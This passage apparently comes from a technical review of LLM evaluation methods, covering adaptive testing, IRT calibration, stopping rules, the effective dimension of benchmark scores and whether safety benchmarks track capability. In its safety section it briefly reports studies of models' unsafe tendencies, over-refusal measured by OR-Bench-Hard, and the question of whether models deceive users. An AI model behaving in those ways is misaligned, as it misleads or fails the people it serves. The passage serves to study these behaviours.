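Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe a system called ATLAS that works as follows:

1. Calibrate the item bank. Collect the answers of many AI models to every item, and estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination, plus a minimum probability of success.
2. Start the new AI model at ability 0, the middle of the scale, and give it the item whose difficulty is closest to 0.
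3. Re-estimate its ability from all its answers so far.
4. Compute the Fisher information of every unused item at that estimate, and give the AI model one of the five most informative items, picked at random.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the standard error reaches a target and the AI model has answered at least 30 items, or until it has answered 500.

In step 3, ATLAS averages over abilities, weighted by their prior probability and their fit to the answers, because the ability that makes the data most likely is infinite after a single correct answer. The random choice in step 4 keeps a few items from dominating every test.

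Choosing items this way saves less than one might expect. Suppose a bank has items of discrimination 1 with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3. For an AI model of ability 0, 74 random items are as informative as 45 perfectly matched ones. For an AI model at the top of the range, it takes 134 random items to equal 45 matched ones. With discrimination 3, an AI model of ability 0 needs 23 random items or five matched ones for the same precision. Matching therefore reduces the number of items needed by a factor of between 1.6 and 5 in this example. Published savings are often much larger, mostly because a full benchmark has many more items than the evaluator's target precision requires.

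### Fluid Benchmarking

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive testing to track models' progress during training. The researchers calibrated each of six benchmarks, including MMLU and the commonsense test HellaSwag, with a separate two-parameter fit to the answers of 102 language models. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points in its training, always giving the most informative remaining item.

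Validity was measured by the difference between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another benchmark for the same skill. A second measure was how much scores jumped between consecutive points in training. Lower values are better for both.

| Items per benchmark | Measure | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by IRT ability | Adaptive items, scored by IRT ability |
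|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rank distance | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | Fluctuation | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Rank distance | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 100 | Fluctuation | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Rank distance | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 500 | Fluctuation | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

On MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking had higher validity and less fluctuation than random sampling, with one-fiftieth as many items. As the table shows, most of the gain in validity comes from scoring answers with IRT, which also works on randomly chosen items. Choosing items adaptively mainly reduces fluctuation, and this advantage remains at 500 items.

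Adaptive selection also avoided faulty items. An incorrect answer key usually gives an item low discrimination, and the selection rule squares the discrimination, so it rarely picks such items. Among 100 MMLU items, random sampling picked 0.75 mislabelled ones on average and Fluid Benchmarking picked 0.01.

Test length can also adapt. Hofmann and colleagues tried stopping the test once the standard error fell below the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model on HellaSwag, reaching that threshold took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

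### ATLAS

ATLAS used a much larger calibration set of more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard, and tested finished models instead of models in training. With a target standard error of 0.1, it needed 41 to 89 items per benchmark. With looser targets it used 30 to 37, and the 30-item minimum often set the test length. Its best-known result is for HellaSwag, where 41 items replaced a bank of 5,600.

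A standard error of 0.1 requires a total information of 100, so those 41 items must average about 2.4 each. No item with a discrimination below 3.1 can provide that much. The saving on HellaSwag therefore depends on having enough items with very high discrimination, which another benchmark may not have.

The table compares ATLAS, at its strictest setting, with 100 random items scored by IRT. Errors are average differences from the result on the whole bank.

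| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random items | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
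| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |

ATLAS estimates ability at least as well as 100 random items do on all five benchmarks, and it uses fewer items. The random items estimate plain accuracy slightly better on three of the five. An evaluator who only wants an average therefore has little reason to choose items adaptively.

The standard errors also look too small on some benchmarks. If a standard error of 0.1 were right, the average ability error would be about 0.08. Part of the excess on HellaSwag comes from ATLAS using a different formula for the whole-bank ability, and with matching formulas the error falls to 0.087. But the errors on WinoGrande and GSM8K are still about 0.14.

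Item selection may be one cause of understated standard errors, because an algorithm that chooses items with the highest estimated information tends to pick those whose discrimination was overestimated in calibration. For example, if the selected items have an estimated discrimination of 1.3 but a true discrimination of 1, the test would stop after 27 items with a reported standard error of 0.3, while the true value would be 0.38.

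Li and colleagues also argue that ability is a better measure than accuracy. Two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande received abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on hard items. When they split each benchmark at random, rankings by ability agreed more closely between the halves than rankings by accuracy did, although the gain was under 0.01 on three of the five benchmarks. Ability also transferred better between benchmarks. The rank correlation between GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions was 0.74 for ability and 0.50 for accuracy.

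These results favour ability over the average score as a measure of general skill, but ability gives more weight to items that better separate models. A user whose requests resemble the easy items may care more about the average.

### Stopping without a calibrated bank

Calibration needs answers from many models, which a new or confidential benchmark doesn't have. *Knowing When to Stop*, from the UK AI Security Institute, adapts only the amount of testing. Its software, optstop, estimates a model's success rate with a hierarchical Bayesian model and stops testing when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. A second rule ends the test when the interval stops shrinking, even if it is still wide.

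In nine settings with about 200 items and ten runs of each, the method would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs. The scores differed from those of the full run by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most. The shortened and full runs draw on the same items, so these comparisons measure the error from stopping early and don't test whether 200 items were enough. In the most extreme case the software stopped after 54 runs, so it used at most 54 of the 200 items.

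Stopping early is most dangerous when failures are rare. When the behaviour under test appears in fewer than 1% of runs, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With a target of 5 points, testing would stop after roughly 350 runs if a simple pass-fail count had no occurrences. That is enough to rule out a rate of 1%, but 350 runs would miss a behaviour with a rate of 0.1% about 70% of the time. None of the nine settings had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, which the paper tests separately in simulations.

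The method assumes that items are interchangeable within a group and arrive in random order. Adaptive item selection breaks the second assumption, so an evaluator can't simply add this stopping rule to an algorithm like ATLAS. Even when the assumptions hold, the intervals can be too narrow. In a simulation of pass-fail results, intervals with nominal 94% coverage contained the true value about 80% of the time.

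### The cost of several abilities

All these savings depend on one ability explaining a model's results on the whole bank. If a system has $d$ separate abilities, such as algebra, case law and Swahili, and each item tests only one of them, reaching a standard error of 0.3 on each ability takes about $45d$ items in total.

Items that draw on several abilities don't reduce this number. Each answer provides information about only one weighted combination of the abilities, and an item whose total discrimination is 1 provides at most 0.25. Dividing the information from $n$ items evenly among $d$ abilities leaves at most $n/(4d)$ for each, and no other division gives a lower average squared error. The number falls only if the abilities are correlated across AI models, so that a result in one area is evidence about another.

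Ten abilities therefore take about 450 items, while an evaluator who treats each of the million cells as separate needs at least a million. Nearly all of this saving comes from the latent model. A fixed test with every item three units too hard would take $246d$ items, which also grows in proportion to $d$. Adaptive choice reduces the multiplier from 246 to 45.

Testing subjects separately takes more items, as the MMLU results show. Li and colleagues treated its 57 subjects as separate tests because each covers a distinct kind of knowledge. With a target standard error of 0.3, a subject typically needed between 10 and 31 items. At about 20 items per subject, the full set needs around 1,100, or 8% of MMLU's 14,042 questions. HellaSwag needed only 0.7% of its items, even with a stricter target. With a target of 0.1, some MMLU subjects ran out of items, including college chemistry, which used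 all 77 in its bank.

### Calibration needs many models

The savings on each new model also depend on first estimating the items' difficulties, which takes answers from many AI models. In the one-parameter model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the same formula gives the standard error of either estimate. Suppose 102 AI models have known abilities, normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Their answers give a standard error of about 0.22 for the difficulty of an item at 0, and about 0.4 for an item at 3. With 3,000 models, the errors fall to 0.04 and 0.07. The hardest items, which an evaluator needs for the strongest systems, are the least well calibrated.

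*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* confirms in simulations that the error in item parameters falls as one over the square root of the number of models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't increase the number of models. For some models, the data include the probability they gave the correct answer. In the simulations, adding 50 such models to 100 pass-fail models improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 pass-fail models. This result assumes that both kinds of answer have the same average, which was not true of real MMLU data from two leaderboards.

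Modeling several abilities makes the shortage worse, because each item needs a separate discrimination parameter for every ability. TinyBenchmarks, a set of benchmarks cut to about 100 items each, used up to 15 abilities estimated from 395 models. That leaves about 25 answers for each item parameter, compared with more than 1,000 in ATLAS. Li and colleagues measured the misfit of TinyBenchmarks at 364 to 647 on a standard scale where values above 0.10 count as poor. Values that large probably mean the fit failed completely. TinyBenchmarks still estimated overall accuracy to within 2 to 5 points, so a calibration that is useless for describing individual items can be adequate for estimating an average.

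Hofmann and colleagues fitted two to five abilities to each benchmark using data from 102 models and found no consistent improvement over fitting one. One ability may be enough for each benchmark, or 102 models may be too few to detect a second.

They have clearer evidence against using one ability for all six benchmarks. When they did this, the estimated ability of the model Amber-6.7B rose during training, although its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, was falling. The fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend, which hid the decline.

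### When adaptive choice can help

Mathematicians have studied whether choosing measurements adaptively helps in general, without assuming a latent ability. A classical theorem, which grew out of work by Bakhvalov and by Traub and Woźniakowski, limits the benefit for linear problems, in which the measurements and the quantity to estimate both depend linearly on an unknown function. If the set of possible functions is convex and symmetric, adaptive choice reduces the worst-case error by a factor of at most two (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2024, *On the power of adaption and randomization*).

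The problem of mapping a system's behaviour fits these conditions if we write the success rate as $0.5 + f(x)$ and assume only the Lipschitz condition from earlier. If $f$ is possible, so is $-f$, and so is the average of any two possible functions. The proof is short:

1. Run the adaptive method on a system that succeeds 50% of the time everywhere, so that $f = 0$, and write down the items it chooses. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) uses these same items as the fixed test for every system.
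2. Let $r$ be the largest value that a possible function can reach anywhere while being zero on all these items, and let $h$ be a function that reaches it. The adaptive method sees the same results for $h$ and $-h$, so it gives the same answer for both and is wrong by at least $r$ for one of them.
3. Now suppose two possible functions, $f$ and $g$, give the same results on the fixed test. Then $(f - g)/2$ is also possible and is zero on every item, so $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $2r$ anywhere. An evaluator who answers with any possible function that matches the results is therefore wrong by at most $2r$.

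Halving the error might still matter a lot, since with 20 factors it would otherwise take about a million times as many items. However, adaptive choice doesn't provide this gain for Lipschitz functions. As in the earlier proof, an adaptive test run on the 50% system still leaves a box empty, so the fixed grid is already optimal.

The theorem fails without symmetry. Krieg and colleagues give a convex example in which the unknown values are arranged in a tree and no value is larger than its parent's. An adaptive method can skip everything below a small value, and its error after $n$ measurements is $1/(n+3)$. No fixed set of $n$ measurements has an error below a constant times $1/(\sqrt{n}\log n)$. Nested categories of failure would behave like this if a narrow category could never have a higher failure rate than the broad one that contains it. Failure rates don't generally follow that rule,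 because a broad category's rate is an average over its parts, and some parts can be worse than the average.

Methods that choose measurements at random are another exception. Stefan Heinrich settled a long-open question by finding problems where adaptive random methods are much better than non-adaptive random ones, even for convex and symmetric sets. Krieg, Novak and Ullrich (2026) show in *On the power of adaption and randomization 2* that, on any convex set, adaptive random methods with $n$ measurements can beat fixed ones with $2n-1$ measurements by a factor of at most $27n$. At 1,000 items this limit is 27,000, which is too large to be useful to an evaluator. Kohler's bound, which also covers adaptive choice, is more informative for smooth functions.

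Adaptive choice helps most when the evaluator knows in advance what shape the failures take. Suppose an assistant handles every document up to some length and fails on every longer one, and there are 1,024 possible limits. Repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range finds the limit in ten items, while a fixed test needs 1,023. The theorem doesn't apply because the set of such systems isn't convex. Averaging two systems with different limits gives a system with two steps instead of one. Adaptive testing with steep IRT items is a noisy version of this search, since an AI model passes most items below its ability and fails most items above it.

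Adaptive testing can also identify the factors behind a cluster of failures. The earlier assistant's success rate, for example, drops from 95% to 10% where five of its ten factors combine badly. Random testing takes about 1,100 attempts on average to find the first failure in this region. It also produces about 55 unrelated failures, most of which disappear when the evaluator reruns them. The evaluator can then identify the five factors that matter by changing each of the ten in turn, with five runs per change, which takes only 50 more runs.

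Adaptive testing lets the evaluator diagnose a failure with few queries, but it doesn't speed up the search for the first failure, because before finding one the evaluator has no result to adapt to. Only outside knowledge, such as the query order that M3-Test learned from other models' failures, can shorten that search.

### What a short test leaves out

Adaptive tests concentrate on items that separate models along one scale, and calibration often discards the others. ATLAS removes items that more than 95% of models answer correctly and items whose results have a correlation below 0.1 with models' total scores. Some of the discarded items are faulty, but others may measure a different skill. In the MMLU data used by *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 121 of 270 high-school mathematics questions and 58 of 100 college mathematics questions had an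 estimated discrimination of zero, so an adaptive test would never choose them. These questions may have been too hard for most of the models, in which case they could be among the most useful for testing a stronger one.

Some items that pass calibration are still never used. On HellaSwag, ATLAS reports an average exposure rate (the share of models that receive a given item) of 3.9%. Each model receives 41 of the 5,600 items, so the average can be that high only if it excludes items that no model received. In that case, the 386 test models together received only about 1,060 items. Li and colleagues recommend content balancing, which requires each test to include items from every topic on a list. This reduces precision somewhat, because the most informative item is often on a topic other than the one required, and it doesn't ensure coverage of topics missing from the list.

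Short tests are also more vulnerable to leaked items. Suppose a model has memorised five of the 45 well-matched items it receives. It would have passed about half of them anyway, so it gains 2.5 correct answers, which raises its estimated ability by about 0.2. The same five items would make almost no difference in a bank of 5,600. The risk grows when many models receive the same items. With ATLAS, two models share between 11% and 24% of their items on average, whereas with a fixed subset they share all of them. Fluid Benchmarking always starts with the same item.

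A calibration may also fit new models poorly. ATLAS tested this on ARC, a set of science questions, by leaving out all 321 models of the Mixtral family and calibrating on the remaining 3,296. The average error in reconstructed accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points, but the ability error barely changed. ATLAS then calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones, and the ability error rose by half, from 0.084 to 0.126. The calibration therefore carries over fairly well to similar models. Both tests used open-weight models from the same leaderboard, so they provide little evidence about far stronger systems.

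Adaptive testing works less well for models stronger than those used to calibrate the item bank. Hofmann and colleagues point out that calibration assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that no calibrating model solved. A stronger model quickly reaches these items, and the evaluator can't tell which of them are harder. If the bank has no items near the new model's ability, every item is a poor match, and adaptive testing no longer reduces the number of items needed. Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly with new results, which means running the full bank on each new generation of models.

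## How many dimensions benchmark scores contain

An adaptive test needs about 45 well-matched items for each separate ability, so its length depends on how many abilities distinguish AI models. Researchers have used tables of existing results to estimate that number at anywhere from about one to 29, partly because they studied different models and benchmarks and partly because they counted abilities in different ways.

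### Components, latent factors and effective dimension

Suppose a score matrix has six benchmarks, with each column rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis first finds the weighted sum of the six scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Each later component, up to the sixth, is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, under the same constraint on the weights. The variances of the components are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, and they add up to 6. The first eigenvalue would be 6 and the rest 0 if the benchmarks were perfectly correlated, and all six would be 1 if the benchmarks were uncorrelated.

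Suppose the eigenvalues are 4.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{6^2}{4.5^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{36}{20.88} \approx 1.7.$$

It equals 1 when one component accounts for all the variance, and $k$ when $k$ components share the variance equally. Other rules give different counts for the same data. A researcher who keeps enough components to cover 85% of the variance would count two, and one who keeps only components with eigenvalues above 1 would count one.

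The effective dimension squares each component's share of the variance, so small components have little effect on it. When the first component holds 75% of the variance, the effective dimension can't exceed $1/0.75^2 \approx 1.8$, whether the remaining 25% is spread over five components or five hundred. A value of 1.7 is therefore compatible with many small but real differences between models.

Factor analysis asks a slightly different question. It splits each benchmark's variance into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark. The shared part comes from a few latent factors, which are latent dimensions and not factors of the input. In matrix form, the correlation matrix is

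$$R = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi,$$

where $\Lambda$ holds the loadings (how strongly each benchmark depends on each latent factor) and the diagonal matrix $\Psi$ holds the specific variances. A benchmark with loadings of 0.8 and 0.3 on two latent factors shares $0.64 + 0.09 = 73\%$ of its variance with the others. The remaining 27% may be noise, or it may be a real ability that no other benchmark in the suite measures. Factor analysis can't tell which, so the only safety benchmark in a suite of coding tests could end up mostly in the leftover part.

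### What BenchScope found in 22 benchmarks

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) calculated the effective dimension of 22 benchmarks in eight domains. For most of them, they subtracted each task's average score from a matrix of $T$ tasks by $N$ models and applied the formula to the result.

A matrix of pure noise gives a useful comparison. If every entry is an independent draw with variance $s^2$, the eigenvalues add up to about $TNs^2$. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries of the $T \times T$ matrix that compares each task with every other. Its $T$ diagonal entries are each about $Ns^2$ and contribute $TN^2s^4$. Its roughly $T^2$ other entries have an average square of $Ns^4$ and contribute $T^2Ns^4$. The effective dimension of noise is therefore about

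$$\frac{(TNs^2)^2}{TN^2s^4 + T^2Ns^4} = \frac{TN}{T+N}.$$

| Benchmark | Tasks × models | Effective dimension | Value for pure noise | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | 134.9 | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | 105.7 | 34.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | 46.8 | 36.4% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | 98.3 | 81.0% |
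| Open LLM Leaderboard, six benchmark scores | 6 × 4,576 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 75.6% |

All the benchmarks are far from pure noise. But noise raises the effective dimension, so a high value can mean that a benchmark tests many abilities or that its items are unreliable.

When Sha and Zhao shuffled BigCodeBench's results to destroy any real structure, only eight or nine of the original components stood out from the shuffled ones. When they split the models at random into halves, only the first component clearly reappeared in both (average correlation 0.86), and the second reappeared less reliably (0.69). They estimate that two or three dimensions are reproducible, and they describe the effective dimension as an upper bound for screening benchmarks, not a count of abilities.

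They attribute BigCodeBench's breadth to its tasks requiring different kinds of reasoning. They report that 100 tasks from a single software library had an effective dimension of about 18, almost the same as 100 tasks from seven libraries (19). The average correlation between two tasks, ignoring sign, is only 0.13. But with 153 models, unrelated tasks would average about 0.065 by chance, so a good part of the apparent variety is probably noise.

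The function-calling leaderboard tests whether models can operate software tools correctly. It has 20 categories but an effective dimension of only 1.5. For example, scores on simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, which are three separate categories, correlate at up to 0.84. Grouping the categories by correlation left seven clusters, which is consistent with an effective dimension of 1.5 because distinguishable clusters can still share one dominant component.

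BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro are nearly interchangeable on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open-weight models on six benchmarks. Their rankings of the models have a correlation of 0.96. Dropping MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimension by less than 0.02, compared with 0.30 for dropping IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions exactly.

The effective dimension also depends on how finely researchers divide a benchmark. MMLU-Pro has an effective dimension of 6.8 when calculated from scores on individual questions and 1.1 when calculated from average scores on its 14 subjects. Averaging hundreds of questions cancels much of the noise, but it also hides real differences between questions within a subject.

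### Eight latent factors in 44 tasks

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 models on 44 tasks, including sentiment classification, summarisation, legal questions and mathematics. They averaged scores over three prompts per task and found eight latent factors. They used two language models to help name each factor from the tasks with the highest loadings on it. The names include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, domain knowledge, graduate-level reasoning, and social and ethical judgment.

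The eight-factor solution was fairly stable. When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, the latent factors rotated by less than 14 degrees. However, the 60 models come from 24 families, so a random removal usually leaves close relatives of the missing models in the data. Leaving out any one task rotated the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. With only six or seven factors, some of the original eight merged or disappeared.

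The evidence for eight factors is weaker than the stability tests suggest. Maimon and colleagues chose that number by keeping eigenvalues above 1 and requiring 85% of the variance. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1. A strong general factor reduces that number by leaving less variance for the others, but the rule still does little to exclude noise. The factor named "social and ethical judgment" is especially weak. Its highest loading is 0.38, on a test of recognising toxic comments, so it accounts for only 14% of the variance in that task.

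Maimon and colleagues also compared their scores with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Across the 13 models with both kinds of result, the average of the eight skill scores correlated at 0.73 with the Arena ranking, while a plain average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86. The skill scores may still describe how two models differ, but this comparison gives no reason to prefer them for predicting overall preference.

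### The count depends on which models are in the table

Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning over stories, correlate at −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known models, but at about +0.5 among all 4,576 models on the leaderboard. This difference affects how well an average can represent both scores. If two standardised scores have correlation $\rho$, the best positive weights give an average that correlates with each at $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which is 0.87 when $\rho$ is +0.5 but only 0.42 when $\rho$ is −0.64.

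Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size, but when they hold size constant, the correlation remains negative in the subset (−0.63) and positive in the full set (+0.32). Some other feature of the selection must be responsible. One possibility is that well-known models have similar overall quality. Among models with about the same total score, a model that is stronger in one skill must be weaker in another, even if the skills are unrelated in general.

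The same effect helps explain why samples limited to the strongest models seem to have more dimensions. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* reports that the effective dimension of the Open LLM Leaderboard rises from 1.88 for 458 models to 2.86 for the better half. For 12 benchmarks it rises from 2.11 to 4.80. In the example with eigenvalues 4.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, suppose general ability is normally distributed and accounts for the first component. Keeping only the better half of the models cuts the variance along that component to 36% of its original value, or about 1.6, and leaves the others unchanged. The effective dimension becomes

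$$\frac{(1.6 + 1.5)^2}{1.6^2 + 0.63} \approx 3.0.$$

So the number of dimensions rises from 1.7 to about 3 even though no model has gained a new ability. The increase still matters to someone choosing between strong models, because these models differ less in general ability and their particular strengths become more important.

Selection may be only part of the explanation. Sha and Zhao ordered all 4,576 models by overall score and analysed them in groups of 500. The effective dimension was 2.65 for the weakest group, fell to 1.40 for models somewhat below the top, and rose again to 2.52 for the strongest. They suggest that leading developers train their models in more varied ways.

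Small samples also make effective dimension hard to interpret, because noise alone can produce a high value. In the 12-benchmark sample of strong models, the effective dimension was 4.80, but only two components stood out from noise. For LiveBench, a suite with seven tasks, the strong sample had 19 models and an effective dimension of 4.74. Pure noise would give about 5.1, and none of the seven components stood out.

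Adding more varied benchmarks also seems to raise the count. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* reports 7.12 dimensions for 49 models on 31 benchmarks, which include coding, writing and work by AI agents. Many of the results were missing, and the analysis replaced them with each benchmark's average. This usually weakens the correlations between benchmarks, so 7.12 is probably too high.

### Few dimensions in scores, many in behaviour

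Even if a few dimensions explain the scores, the data don't show that a few tests can describe how models behave, because all these methods analyse differences between the tested models on the existing items.

The effective dimension depends only on how models' scores differ, so it can't reveal a weakness that every model shares, however serious. If all 60 models fail every request that combines Swahili, a spreadsheet and vague instructions, the columns for those items contain only zeros. Subtracting the average leaves zeros again, and the effective dimension is the same as it would be without those items.

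Someone could add 50 more mathematics benchmarks to a suite, find each time that one component explains the scores, and learn nothing about whether the models deceive users.

Even a trait that the suite measures can add too little variance to notice. Suppose half the models fail in the weak region described earlier, which contains about five of 5,000 random items. If every item has the same variance, these failures account for at most 0.1% of the total variance. That adds no more than one millionth to the sum of squared shares in the formula for the effective dimension.

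Different abilities can also vary together. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both grow with age. One component would summarise them well, but teaching children more words would not make them taller. The general factor in model scores may work similarly, with larger and more recent models improving at nearly everything. Sha and Zhao note among their limitations that tasks with matching results may test one capability, or separate ones that happen to rise together in current models. If the capabilities are separate, a developer who trains heavily on one task could raise its score without raising the others.

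Finding only one component in benchmark scores is weak evidence that models differ in a single ability. Finding several reproducible components is stronger evidence that they differ in more than one, because reliable scores would show one dominant component if models differed in only one way.

### Do safety traits follow general capability?

Most of the score matrices above contain mainly capability benchmarks, and a gap in them would matter most for safety. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. More recent results are more mixed.

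Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark. Capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed about as strongly as those with the same label, which is what a general factor would produce. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly.

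In one study, model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues also found that BBQ shares a latent factor with tests of whether one sentence follows from another. A model with good reading comprehension can answer many of the questions correctly, whatever biases it shows in open conversation. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so an apparent reduction in bias could mostly reflect better reasoning.

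Weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they measure different traits, because noise also weakens agreement. If half the variance in each of two benchmarks' scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 shows up as 0.4. Desai and colleagues mainly suspect that benchmark designers mean different things by the same word.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimated the abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One latent factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The first factor was refusal strictness. Models that scored well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. These opposing scores would partly cancel out in a total across the benchmarks. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer formed a second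 factor that was almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01), while the third factor had a correlation of 0.65 with strictness.

This analysis of 134 models is the best evidence that safety scores have more than one dimension. But its second and third factors each depend mainly on two benchmarks, so they could change if researchers add others. Separating the safety traits also doesn't show how each one relates to capability.

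*PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' tendency towards unsafe behaviour with their ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between rating and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the strongest unsafe tendencies, while Claude 4 Sonnet combined a high rating with much safer behaviour. LMArena ratings are based on human votes, which are only one measure of capability, but the result is hard to reconcile with a single factor behind both capability and safety.

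*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how small samples can mislead. It initially found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks for AI agents. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks, and the other benchmark measures how often models correctly judge harmless records of agents' actions to be harmless. The rank correlation between them was −0.64 with seven models but +0.02 with 18. If two benchmarks are unrelated, their rank correlation across seven models has a standard deviation of about 0.41, so −0.64 was not strong evidence of a trade-off.

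Across all 18 models, the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and a comparison with random data retained no latent factors. The researchers rightly make no claim about latent structure, because with so few models, the lack of a common factor could mean either that agent safety has many dimensions or that the sample is too small to detect a common factor.

These studies suggest that some scores labelled as safety measures, such as accuracy on BBQ, correlate with general capability, while refusal strictness and unsafe behaviour by agents often don't. Evaluators therefore can't drop safety benchmarks just because capability scores have few dimensions.

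### A bound on what leaderboards can distinguish

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* uses the effective dimension to derive a limit on what can be learned from a leaderboard. It represents a capability profile as a convex body, a solid shape without dents, inside a ball of radius $R$. In practice, $R$ is the distance from the average to the model farthest from it in the score table. Each benchmark measures the body's width in one direction. Two bodies with the same width in all $m$ measured directions can still differ in unmeasured directions.

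A body's width can change only gradually as the direction turns. At an angle $\omega$ from the nearest benchmark, two profiles with matching scores can therefore differ by at most about $2R\omega$, plus a measurement tolerance $\varepsilon$. By the same covering argument as in the empty-box proof, $m$ well-placed directions in $d$ dimensions leave gaps proportional to $m^{-1/(d-1)}$. The bound is

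$$\varepsilon + C R\, m^{-1/(d-1)},$$

where $C$ depends on $d$ and, weakly, on $m$. Halving the second term takes $2^{d-1}$ times as many benchmarks, which is four times as many when $d = 3$ and 16 times as many when $d = 5$.

The exponential growth comes from treating a profile as a solid body. If a profile were instead a point with $d$ coordinates and each benchmark a weighted sum of them, $d$ independent noiseless benchmarks would determine the point exactly. As evidence for the body model, the paper reports that weighted sums of five principal components predict each of its 12 benchmarks well, but this finding supports the point model at least as much.

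The paper then estimates the bound for three sets of strong models as $2R\omega$, dropping the small terms. These estimates are its main results, and they can't be right.

| Set of strong models | Reported difference | Largest possible difference ($2R$) | Reported angle $\omega$ | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 benchmarks | 21.2 | 10.1 | 2.10 | 1.57 |
| Extended suite, 12 benchmarks | 27.6 | 14.6 | 1.89 | 1.57 |
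| LiveBench, 7 tasks | 16.1 | 8.6 | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Two bodies inside a ball of radius $R$ can be at most $2R$ apart, and all three reported values are about twice that. The paper also assumes that the bodies are symmetric about the centre of the ball, which lowers the limit to $R$. The reported angles are impossible too. A direction and its opposite give the same width, so the paper's formula uses the absolute value of the cosine, and no angle can exceed $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$.

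Correcting the angles wouldn't make the bound useful. For 12 well-spread benchmarks in five dimensions, the paper gives an upper limit of 1.06 on the angle. Even that value makes $2R\omega$ equal to 15.5, which exceeds the diameter of 14.6, so the bound is true but uninformative for suites of this size. An appendix gives 1.91 instead of 27.6 for the same 12 benchmarks, but it uses a formula that applies only to two dimensions.

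The paper claims that the blind spot is 52 to 127 times as large as statistical noise and 26 to 385 times as large as the gap between the top two models. Both claims depend on the impossible values, so both fail. Even with valid values, a large ratio in the second comparison wouldn't show that the ranking is wrong, because it compares the largest possible difference in any direction with a difference in average scores.

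The measured effective dimensions still hold, since they come directly from the correlations between benchmarks. The least technical part of the theorem also holds. In directions that no benchmark measures, the scores do not limit how much two models can differ, so the only limit is the assumed size of the ball.

### Choosing benchmarks and testing the ranking

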